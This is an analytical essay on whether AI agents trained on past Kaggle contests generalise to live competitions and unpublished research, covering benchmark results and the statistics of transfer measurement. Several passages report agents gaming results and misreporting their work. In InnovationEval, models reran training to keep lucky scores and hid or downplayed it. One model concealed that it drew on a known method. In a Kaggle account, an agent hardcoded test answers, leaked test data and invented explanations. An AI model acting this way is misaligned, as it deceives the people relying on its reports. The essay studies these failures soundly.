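| Contest | Rank | Teams | Position in field | Equivalent medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground Series, season 5, episode 9 | 4 | 1,966 | Top 0.2% | Gold |
| Impostor Hunt (spotting fake texts) | 26 | 1,037 | Top 2.5% | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | Top 4.4% | Silver |
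| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | Top 5.9% | Gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | Top 9.8% | Silver |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | Top 10.9% | Bronze |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | Top 11.9% | Silver |
| DIG4BIO Raman | 22 | 167 | Top 13.2% | Silver |

On average, CoMind outperformed 92.6% of entrants. It placed in the top 5% in three contests and in the top 1% in one of those. The contests were still running months after OpenAI had finalized the version of o4-mini that CoMind used, so the model's training data can't have included the winners' write-ups. Evidently, a general-purpose model in a good scaffold can compete on problems that have no published winning solution.

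### Why 92.6% and 36% can't be subtracted

On the 75 past competitions in MLE-bench, CoMind won medals in 36%, again using o4-mini. This can't be compared directly with the live figure, which is the share of rivals beaten. All eight live ranks would have earned a medal, so the medal rate is, strangely, much higher on live contests (100%) than on past ones. The share of rivals beaten is also higher on live contests. In a separate test on 20 Lite competitions, CoMind beat 66.8% of the human field on average, though with only 5 hours and an eighth of the processor cores.

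It would be odd if new problems were really that much easier for CoMind than old ones. The two sets of results differ in several other ways:

- **Timing.** The live ranks are snapshots of public leaderboards, taken while other teams were still improving. Two of the fields had only 51 and 67 teams. MLE-bench compares agents with final private leaderboards.
- **Difficulty.** CoMind won medals in 13 of MLE-bench's 22 low-complexity competitions but in only 14 of the other 53. Nobody has rated the eight live contests on the same scale.
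- **Outside data.** On past contests, the developers kept CoMind away from public datasets, because some might contain the test rows. They describe no such restriction for the live contests.

CoMind's developers built a scaffold around an existing model and didn't train the model on competitions, so even a perfectly matched pair of figures wouldn't measure the effect of competition training.

### Borrowing from public notebooks

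A live contest has no published winning solution, but it may have a lot of published code. The ten MLE-bench competitions examined in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) have between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks each. Entrants often start from a strong notebook and improve it. CoMind does this systematically, downloading the top-scoring notebooks, the most popular discussions, and any datasets and models they mention.

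CoMind scored higher than the best public notebook in five of the eight contests it entered. In Impostor Hunt, it ranked 26th of 1,037 without beating the best public notebook, so anyone who had submitted that notebook unchanged would have ranked at least about as high. A place in the top 2.5% can therefore require little more than choosing the right public notebook to copy.

CoMind's developers looked into what went wrong in that contest. The dataset was so small that the evaluator could check solutions on only 10 examples. Within seven hours CoMind was getting all 10 right, so it could no longer tell which solutions were better. Votes were also a poor guide, because many popular notebooks just combined or reused the outputs of stronger ones. Choosing notebooks by their public score is also risky, because the agent can inherit any overfitting to the public rows without submitting anything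 itself.

Access to notebooks doesn't guarantee a better result. CoMind's developers also gave public material to AIDE, the Kaggle scaffold that Chan and colleagues used, and measured the share of the human field it beat:

| AIDE with o4-mini | All 20 Lite competitions | Four tabular ones | Three text classification ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public material | 51.2% | 48.3% | 61.0% |
| One popular notebook per draft | 46.9% | 67.3% | 15.7% |
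| Search over notebooks and discussions | 51.0% | 68.8% | 33.8% |

The notebooks helped a lot on tabular problems and hurt on text, but three or four contests are too few to be sure of either effect. CoMind itself did worse without public material, partly because it produced fewer valid submissions. But it doesn't depend entirely on notebooks. On nine combinatorial optimization problems, which have no notebooks to copy, it averaged a normalized score of 0.887, while three other methods with the same model averaged between 0.784 and 0.834.

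Public notebooks could hide a real gain from competition training. If the best notebook beats 90% of the field, a weak model can match that by copying it, and a much better model that improves on it slightly might beat 93%. The gap between the models would then be 3 percentage points, when it might have been 30 without the notebooks. Running both models with and without access to public code would show how much the notebooks narrow the gap.

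### Choosing which contests to report

Anyone can enter many contests and publish only the best results. Suppose an average agent enters 16 contests and is equally likely to finish anywhere in each field. On average, it would beat half its rivals across all 16 contests, but about 74% in its best eight.

CoMind's developers say that their eight contests cover a range of subjects but give no rule for choosing them. Selection alone probably does not explain the results, because even the worst of the eight was in the top 13.2%, and an average agent would have to enter about 60 contests to get eight results that good. Milder selection, such as leaving out a few failures, could still have raised the average by several points. Publishing the list of contests before entering them would remove this doubt.

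### From old olympiads to a new one

Competitive programming offers the closest match to training on past contests and then entering a new one, although contestants write algorithms that must pass hidden tests instead of training a predictive model on a dataset. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained two models on past problems drawn from a collection of 22,000. They tested the models on the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which has six problems worth 100 points each.

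The smaller model, Nano, has 30 billion parameters. It learned from a stronger model's recorded reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. The larger one, Ultra, has 550 billion parameters and had only the first kind of training on contest problems. The table gives scores out of 600:

| | Nano | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025, one attempt, before training | 130 | 273 |
| IOI 2025, one attempt, after training | 291 | 304 |
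| IOI 2025, five rounds of attempts, after training | 468 | 502 |
| IOI 2026, live | Not entered | 535.4 |

In each of the five rounds, the model writes up to 200 solutions to a problem, and a program picks 10 varied ones to submit. The model gets their scores before the next round. The five rounds use all 50 submissions that contestants get per problem.

For IOI 2026, the team retrained Ultra on recordings from a better teacher, GLM-5.2, which had raised its one-attempt score on the 2025 problems to about 356. They also increased the last round to 1,000 candidate solutions. The system ran during the contest, without internet access, on up to 760 GPUs. It scored 535.4, well above the gold-medal line of 361.12 and the best human score of 498.27. The run was unofficial and the organizers didn't supervise it. Five later runs with the standard procedure scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so the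 live score wasn't unusually high for the system.

The scores of 130 and 291 are Nano's, but the 535.4 is from Ultra, which is 18 times as large and had many more attempts, so the three scores don't show one model's progress. Reinforcement learning on contest problems contributed little. Nano had already reached 280 points by imitation, and reinforcement learning added 11. Ultra was not trained with reinforcement learning on contest problems.

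The live run gives strong evidence that the system can solve new problems. Nobody outside the olympiad had seen the 2026 problems, and the trained system scored at least as well on them as on the 2025 set. The gold-medal cutoff fell from 438 points in 2025 to 361 in 2026, so the new problems were probably harder for people. If the system had relied on remembered solutions, it should have done much worse on the 2026 problems.

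A transfer ratio would divide the trained model's gain over the starting model in 2026 by its gain in 2025, so calculating it requires both models' scores in both years. Ficek and colleagues don't report the starting model's score for IOI 2026, or its score on the 2025 problems with the five-round procedure. Suppose the trained model scored 500 in 2025 and 520 in 2026, and the starting model scored 440 in 2025. The ratio would be 30/60 = 0.5 if the starting model scored 490 in 2026, but 60/60 = 1 if it scored 460.

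The team also used IOI 2025 to choose the teacher and the settings. This probably inflates the trained model's 2025 score a little, which would make the ratio look too low. NVIDIA can still run the missing comparison, because even though the 2026 problems are now public, a copy of the starting model saved before the contest can't have learned from them.

Even a high ratio would apply only partly to Kaggle. A programming contest shows exactly which parts of a problem a solution has solved, but a machine learning contest returns a noisy score on a sample of the data, and much of the skill in machine learning is knowing when to distrust a score.

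### People who enter with AI agents

In other successful entries, a person was still in charge. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes how one entrant won the March 2026 Playground contest, which involved predicting which telecom customers would leave, with help from GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments, and the winning solution combined 150 of the resulting models in four layers. The entrant supplied the plan, which was to explore the data, build simple models, improve the inputs, and then combine everything. He also suggested some of the ideas, and he recommends asking agents to read forums and public code for more.

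The win shows how much faster experiments become when agents write the code. But an experienced competitor had given the agents a method known to work, so it's unclear how they would have done alone. Customer churn is also a familiar kind of tabular problem.

Lukyanenko's *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal* shows more clearly what the person contributes. His team came 93rd of more than 6,000 in a contest to predict underground geology from oil wells. Agents wrote essentially all his code, but he decided what to try. Claude repeatedly tried to hardcode answers for the three visible test wells, although Kaggle replaces them with hidden ones for scoring. Agents also let test information leak into training, switched datasets without telling him, and made up explanations for changes in the score. An autonomous entrant would have had nobody to catch such mistakes.

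Autonomous agents can also succeed in other contest formats. PulseAugur's *AI agent tops OpenAI hiring competition with autonomous research* reports that Aiden, an agent from Weco, ran for 22 days in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest. It set 7 of the 47 official records, more than any human participant. Aiden and the human participants built on each other's work, so the record count doesn't separate its skill from theirs.

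AgentDS, a contest described in the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), allows a cleaner comparison. For ten days in October 2025, 29 teams worked on data science problems and could use any AI tools they liked. The organizers also ran AI systems without human help and scored them the same way, which shows where each would have ranked among the teams. The same design could compare a competition-trained model with its starting model.

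CoMind's results are usually described as a comparison with human competitors, but some of those competitors were probably using AI too. As more teams use AI, an agent of fixed ability will rank lower. Comparing two models in the same contest mostly avoids this problem, because both face the same rivals.

### Entering a trained model and its starting model

A single team could submit predictions from both models, hide the public scores from the models, and look up the private scores after the contest closes. Kaggle releases private scores after the deadline, which let Bönisch and Losaria compare the public and private scores of submitted notebooks.

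MLExpert would suit live competitions in one respect, because its advantage doesn't depend on its own scaffold. In Claude Code, a general-purpose coding tool, it won medals in 69.7% of attempts on Lite, compared with 42.4% for its starting model. An outside group with access to MLExpert could therefore enter both models using ordinary software.

Contests have no common rule on AI agents, and hosts may limit which models can take part. ML Marathon, a university event that runs its challenges on Kaggle, describes coding agents as "allowed and expected" in its *Code of Conduct & Rules*, but individual challenges may permit only models with public weights or restrict hardware and datasets. Another platform, DrivenData, bars tools such as Codex and ChatGPT from one contest because they may keep the data that entrants upload, but it lets entrants run downloaded models on their own machines. Frontis-MA1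 and its starting model both have public weights, so under a rule like DrivenData's they could enter a contest that is closed to the leading commercial models.

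## Unpublished and laboratory-internal research problems

The answer to a live Kaggle competition is unpublished, but the host has already chosen the question, the data and the metric. Researchers have to make those choices themselves, deciding which version of a vague question is worth answering, what evidence would settle it and when to abandon an approach. They often have no single metric to improve and no standard method to start from, so habits learned from Kaggle's format help little.

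Some research tests use papers that are already public. In *ResearchGym* (2026), for example, an agent based on GPT-5 beat the supplied baselines in only one of 15 runs. Other tests use problems whose answers the model can't have read. General-purpose models have done poorly on these so far, but testers haven't used them to compare a competition-trained model with the model it was trained from.

### Matching a paper the model had not read

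The research group Epoch AI built its InnovationEval test around a single paper. The agent had to invent a new post-training method (a way to improve a language model after its initial training on text) that beat a strong existing baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a January 2026 method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The first two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

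Epoch scored each agent by how much of SDPO's improvement it matched:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60 (invented numbers), an agent whose method scored 53.5 would have achieved 35% of the gain. Sol achieved 35% on a generous count. But its method made training much slower, and a slower method has more time to improve even if it is no better. At similar training times, and without the parts of the method that broke the task's rules, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from older methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

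Both models reported better results than their methods justified. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If ten runs of the same method differ only by luck, the best will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so an ineffective method can appear to work. The models' recorded reasoning shows that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol omitted its own.

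Kaggle entrants also try many versions and keep the best one, but their scores on the private test set later reveal if that version was just lucky. In InnovationEval, people had to find the lucky runs by checking the agents' work. These results show that an agent's own account of a research result is much weaker evidence than a score on hidden labels. They can't show whether practice on competitions makes agents more likely to try many versions and keep the best one.

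### Knowing the method and making it work

Newer models came out before Epoch finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye expected the task to be easier for these models because they would not have to come up with the idea themselves.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Astra didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original paper's score. Epoch also gave the older Fable 5 the full text of the paper, but that model still scored lower than the paper did.

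Fable 5 provides the cleanest comparison because the same model attempted the task with and without the answer. Astra is a newer model than Sol, so its higher score could reflect greater ability as well as memory, though Owen and Bye attribute most of the difference to memory. Knowing the method was not enough for either Fable 5 or Astra to succeed.

This matters for the claim that memory explains competition gains, because a model that remembers how someone won an old Kaggle contest still has to make the method work to earn a medal. But recall probably helps more on Kaggle than it did here. Many winning Kaggle solutions combine standard tools that a model has used thousands of times, whereas SDPO changes how a language model learns, and each attempt to get it right takes a costly training run.

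InnovationEval has covered only one paper so far, and Fable 5's low score may understate what Anthropic's best models can do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch used the limited version, part of the low score comes from this restriction rather than a lack of skill.

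### Two unpublished questions, graded by their authors

Kirgis and colleagues' own test, which they call a shadow evaluation, took one research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question, with no target score, and wrote a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's versions as if they were conference submissions.

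One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model was built for. Kaggle competitors often face a similar problem, because test data can differ from training data, but here the agent also had to choose its data and decide what counted as success.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credit for GPUs and full access to the web. It could also ask several AI reviewing tools for comments. The authors gave these scores:

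| Criterion | Personas | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agent handled the engineering well. It reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, handle logistics such as passwords, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the team's 11 collaborators who gave predictions before seeing any results had expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix.

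The research itself was much weaker. Both reviewers found the agent's first ideas sensible and close to what they had first tried themselves, but the agent dropped those ideas after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. On the personas question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the tabular question, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

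The agent's reviewing tool never recommended accepting either paper. The agent mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, and it finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent. Competition training might make an agent less likely to stop early. Ace-30B, for example, kept improving its solutions after its starting model had mostly stopped improving. But a Kaggle competition gives a model no practice in replacing a weak research question or recognizing that its data can't answer the question.

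Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in these runs. The agent dropped its more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. They later gave the tabular question to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had inflated its scores in InnovationEval, and Sol honestly reported a negative result. Sol may have behaved differently because InnovationEval, unlike the shadow evaluation, set a number to beat. This is a guess based on only one run of each kind, but it would be worth testing on models trained heavily for scores.

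### The scaffold and the reviewers

A shadow evaluation measures the scaffold, the program surrounding the model, as well as the model itself. One reader raised this objection in a comment on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by two members of the team. How well an agent keeps track of time, calls in reviewers and decides when to stop exploring depends partly on the scaffold. OpenClaw also had a bug that forced 14 restarts on the tabular question and five on the personas question, and the agent lost some of its working context each time.

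The run with Sol was meant to check whether OpenClaw was at fault. It used Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same time and budget. Sol also managed its budget badly, but it spent all $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had mostly worked without one. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no original contribution. A fault in OpenClaw therefore can't explain the whole result, although a scaffold designed for research might do better than either.

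The model's settings also affected the results. In earlier trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the authors.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Either fact could have lowered the scores. But some faults don't depend on taste. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and the personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the original had 15. The AI reviewers also raised many of the same criticisms as the authors. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have agreed too.

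The design's largest gap is that it has no human comparison. The original authors spent far longer than six days and used far more computing power. A good researcher with only six days might also have produced a paper that a conference would reject, but probably wouldn't have given up on the best ideas in the first few hours. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They published the reviews and other records so that people with different views can check their interpretation.

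### Tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested both kinds of task on a larger scale in November 2026. It measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

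The models did worse on tasks where someone had to judge the quality of the work. When they designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

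The rate of progress is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data on how long tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

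Models also fall short on other tests of open-ended work. *FrontierML* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives agents 12 hours and powerful GPUs for each of 25 research challenges and requires them to devise their own experiments and metrics. All five models tested fell below its target. Epoch tested models on its own staff's regular work, including planning research projects and graphic design. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). That is far better than the shadow evaluations might suggest, but Epoch gave marks for partly finished work, while a conference either accepts a paper or rejects it.

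Models are strongest on checkable tasks, which developers can reward automatically, but weak transfer is only one possible explanation for their worse results on open-ended tasks. Open-ended tasks may also be harder, and experts may hold them to a higher standard. Training on checkable tasks could have helped a lot with research and still left models well short of what the experts wanted.

### Problems from inside the laboratories

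AI companies have a large supply of problems that outsiders have never seen. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

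OpenAI published more detailed measurements in November. The success rates below come from Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*:

| Work inside OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Checking on training runs | 79% |
| Research tasks of two to four hours | 46% |
| Complex code for running trained models | 25% |

Unfamiliar engineering can evidently be as hard for an agent as an open research question, since the lowest of these rates is for an engineering task. The agents in the shadow evaluations handled all their engineering, but they were writing fairly small programs of their own. Code that runs large models inside a company has to work with other complicated software, much of which may never have been public.

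Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal results with public benchmarks, using the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For OpenAI's models, an estimate based on public benchmark scores was 33 times the figure from the company's own work, and for Google's it was 41 times. His calculations imply that the figures based on internal work were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

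Tasks that nobody could finish may contribute to a gap this wide, which would otherwise look like strong evidence of teaching to the test. If 15% of the requests inside a company are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the instructions are unclear, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.80/0.85 = 0.94), and it might manage that only on very short tasks. Benchmark designers usually remove impossible tasks. Naam responds to this objection and to others, including the suggestion that Anthropic's models may be far ahead. Even if the gap is real, it is a difference between two kinds of task for one model, not between the same model with and without a particular kind of training.

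Company documents can also leave out relevant results. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI promoted GPT-5.6 Sol by saying it had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on a high level of access to the company, including some of its internal evidence. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

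Such a speed-up is compatible with the rejected papers, because models can save researchers a lot of time on code and experiments while people choose the questions. But readers can't check how METR reached its estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Comparing a trained model with a matched one

A low score on a research problem shows that the model couldn't do the work with that scaffold and budget. Finding out what competition training contributed requires running the starting model on the same problems, as it does with new competitions.

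None of the research tests described here includes that comparison. They used finished commercial models, whose training mixes many kinds of task. Some of those models may have been trained on hundreds of Kaggle competitions and others on few, and it isn't possible to tell which from their research scores.

The competition-trained model has had more training than the starting model, so a gain over the starting model could come from extra training in general. A second control, given the same amount of reinforcement learning on other coding tasks, would help. If the competition-trained model beat both, the benefit would come from the competitions and not just from more practice in running code and recovering from errors.

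The usual transfer ratio is hard to interpret here because the InnovationEval gain is measured as a share of SDPO's improvement and the Kaggle gain is measured in medal rate. Dividing one by the other doesn't give the fraction of skill that carried over. It is clearer to report the research gain by itself and compare it with the gain of the model trained on other coding tasks.

AI companies are best placed to run this comparison because they have the internal problems, the training tasks and saved copies of their models. But a company that mixes competitions with other tasks throughout training has no saved copy from just before the competitions began. It would have to train again without them, which is more practical with a small model than with its largest one. METR could run or check the comparison at a company that gave it enough access. The company could then publish the difference in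 scores while keeping the problems secret, though Anthropic's redactions suggest that even this might take some negotiation.

Outside groups can start with the public weights of Frontis-MA1 and its starting model. MLExpert is less suitable because it was also trained on recorded experiments based on scientific papers. Running InnovationEval on a pair of models at its original scale would take 6,000 GPU-hours, or 18,000 for three runs of each model. Epoch would need a paper other than SDPO, which appeared in January 2026. The starting model came out in April, so both models may have been trained on text about SDPO.

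The tabular question from the shadow evaluations may still be usable. The original paper was not yet public in August, and Frontis-MA1's developers released its weights in July, so neither model can have learned the answer in training. The agents would have to work without open web access in case the paper has since become public. This design would also answer much of the objection about biased reviewers. The authors would still know that an AI wrote both papers, but they needn't know which model wrote which, and any general dislike of AI papers would affect both scores alike.

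A model with 35 billion parameters may be too weak for this test. If the models from both papers each scored 1 out of 6, a real difference between them could go unnoticed. Research tasks with partial credit would detect smaller differences. *ResearchGym* divides its problems into sub-tasks, and the GPT-5 agent completed 26.5% of them on average but beat the baselines only once. Because *ResearchGym*'s answers are public, an evaluator would need to divide unpublished problems in the same way.

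## How large a drop would show teaching to the test

A model trained on old competitions will often score lower on fresh ones, but no drop, however large, proves teaching to the test by itself. The useful measure is how much of the trained model's lead over its starting model disappears on fresh tasks. Measuring that takes far more than the 22 tasks in MLE-bench Lite.

### What a raw drop contains

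A test set is only a sample of the problems it could have contained. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, use this fact to split a change in error rate into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here S is the old test set, S′ is the new one, D and D′ are the populations they come from, and L is a model's error rate. The first bracket measures how closely developers have fitted the model to the particular examples in the old set. The second measures how much harder the new population is for the model, and the third measures the effect of chance in drawing the new examples.

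Teaching to the test can affect the first two brackets, because a model can learn the answers to certain old competitions or the habits of old competitions in general. But the second bracket also grows when the new tasks are simply harder for everyone. One model's scores can't separate these causes, but adding the starting model's scores gives a better measure, the difference between gains:

difference = (trained − starting, on old tasks) − (trained − starting, on fresh tasks)

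Two invented cases show how badly the raw drop can mislead:

| Medal rate | Fresh tasks are harder | Fresh tasks are easier |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, old → fresh | 70% → 50% | 70% → 65% |
| Starting model, old → fresh | 40% → 20% | 40% → 65% |
| Raw drop of the trained model | 20 points | 5 points |
| Gain on old tasks | 30 points | 30 points |
| Gain on fresh tasks | 30 points | 0 points |
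| Difference between gains | 0 points | 30 points |
| Transfer ratio | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, the model loses 20 points even though everything it learned carried over. In the second, nothing carried over, since the starting model did just as well as the trained one on the fresh tasks, but the drop is only 5 points because those tasks were so easy.

### Lucky versions and scores near the top

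Developers often save several versions of a model during training and publish the one with the best benchmark score, which is partly luck. Suppose five versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring one will score about 5.8 points above its true level on average. If the true gain is 24.2 points on both old and fresh tasks, the measured gain on the old ones will be 30, and the transfer ratio will be 0.8 instead of 1. Subtracting the starting model's scores doesn't correct for this error, because the starting model wasn't picked this way. Running the chosen version again on the old tasks and using only the new scores removes it.

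Selecting the fresh tasks can cause the opposite error. To leave room for improvement, an evaluator might keep only new competitions in which the starting model failed a trial run. If that trial also counts as the starting model's score, any medal the trained model wins looks like a gain, even if it learned nothing from training. The evaluator needs one set of runs to choose the tasks and another to score the starting model.

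Scores near 100% cause a different problem, because they leave little room to rise. A rise from 40% to 70% multiplies the odds of a medal by 3.5. If the starting model already wins medals in 85% of the fresh competitions, the same increase in odds raises that rate to only 95%. The gain is 10 points instead of 30, and the transfer ratio is a third, although training improved the odds equally on both sets. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by choosing sets where the starting model scores about the same, or they can also report the change in odds.

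### How many tasks the comparison needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model succeeds on a share p of n tasks in one run, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a 50% medal rate on 22 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25/22) = 0.107, or about 11 points, and the 95% interval runs from 29% to 71%. Recht and colleagues had 10,000 new images for their ImageNet test, so they could measure accuracy to within about 1 point.

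Comparing two rates adds their errors together. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between an old and a fresh set, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Near a 50% medal rate, each set needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 390 tasks.

This is five times the size of the full MLE-bench. Running the trained and starting models on the same tasks helps, because some of the variation in difficulty then cancels. Repeating each run helps too. Miller's formula for such a paired comparison, with K runs per model on each task, is

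n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_trained/K + σ²_starting/K) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest gain worth detecting, ω² is the variance of the true gain from task to task, and each σ² is a model's average variance between runs of the same task. Miller's illustrations supply convenient values. If the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, σ² is 1/6. If the two models' chances also have a correlation of 0.5, ω² is 1/12. With those values, the number of tasks needed is:

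| Design | To detect a gain of 10 points | To detect a difference between gains of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each model, one run | 390 | 785 per set |
| Same tasks for both models, one run | 327 | 654 per set |
| Same tasks, three runs each | 153 | 305 per set |
| Same tasks, ten runs each | 92 | 183 per set |

The last column is twice the middle one because the difference between gains has the errors of both gains. (Miller's own example, a 3-point difference on a question-and-answer benchmark, comes to 969 questions. It uses 1/9 for ω² where the stated assumptions imply 1/12, which would bring the number down to about 730.)

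Larger differences take fewer tasks to detect, and tripling the difference divides the number of tasks needed by nine. If a 30-point gain on old competitions disappeared entirely on fresh ones, about 34 tasks in each set would be enough with three runs. But only roughly ten larger Kaggle contests will have opened since the release of Frontis-MA1, the best candidate for such a test. With ten fresh competitions and 75 old ones, an evaluator would have only about an even chance of detecting a complete failure to transfer.

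Continuous scores require fewer tasks than medals, because a medal shows only whether a result cleared a threshold. If results follow a bell curve and half of them clear the threshold, counting medals takes about 57% more tasks than averaging the underlying scores. If only a tenth clear it, counting medals takes almost three times as many. HumanRank, the share of the human field that a submission beats, keeps more information than medals do, though it still compresses differences near the top of the leaderboard.

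Related competitions have the opposite effect and increase the standard error. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, made by translating 250 problems into several languages. When Miller grouped the translations of each problem together, the standard error for one of Anthropic's models rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. An evaluator who counts 40 Playground contests as 40 independent tasks may also be underestimating the standard error.

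### Why three runs don't measure the luck of the tasks

Many machine learning engineering papers run a benchmark three times and report the spread between the runs. That spread reflects how consistent the agent is on those particular tasks, but not how its score would change with other tasks.

An agent that always wins a medal in 11 of the 22 Lite competitions and never in the other 11 scores exactly 50% in every run, so the spread between runs is zero. But the standard error from choosing tasks is still about 11 points, so a different sample of 22 competitions could easily have given it 40% or 60%. Treating the 66 attempts as separate tasks would wrongly give a standard error of 6 points. Miller advises averaging the runs for each task first, then computing the standard error across tasks.

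This kind of mistake seems common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

The spread between runs is the right measure for judging whether a model improved on the 22 tasks in Lite, but transfer concerns other tasks. Under the same assumptions as in the table, a gain measured on Lite with three runs has a standard error of 9.4 points. This gives Frontis-MA1's gain of 21 points an interval from about 3 to 40. The gain probably reflects a real improvement on tasks like these, but results from Lite alone can't establish whether that improvement is small or very large.

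### ImageNet: lower scores, same rankings

The best-known drop on a fresh test set occurred even though gains on the old test carried over in full. Researchers had used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to compare image classifiers for almost ten years, often tuning their models on the same test images. Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers from a decade of research lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it.

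If years of tuning had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most. Instead, the order of the models hardly changed, and the better ones lost slightly less. Their accuracies followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

The slope works like a transfer ratio across many models. Each point gained on the old images came with 1.11 points on the new ones. AlexNet, an early neural network, scored 56.5% on the old images and 44.0% on the new ones. The best model on the old images scored 82.9% and 72.2%, a gain over AlexNet of 26.4 points on the old set and 28.2 on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the slope was 1.69, partly because the best models were already close to 100% on the old images and had little room to improve.

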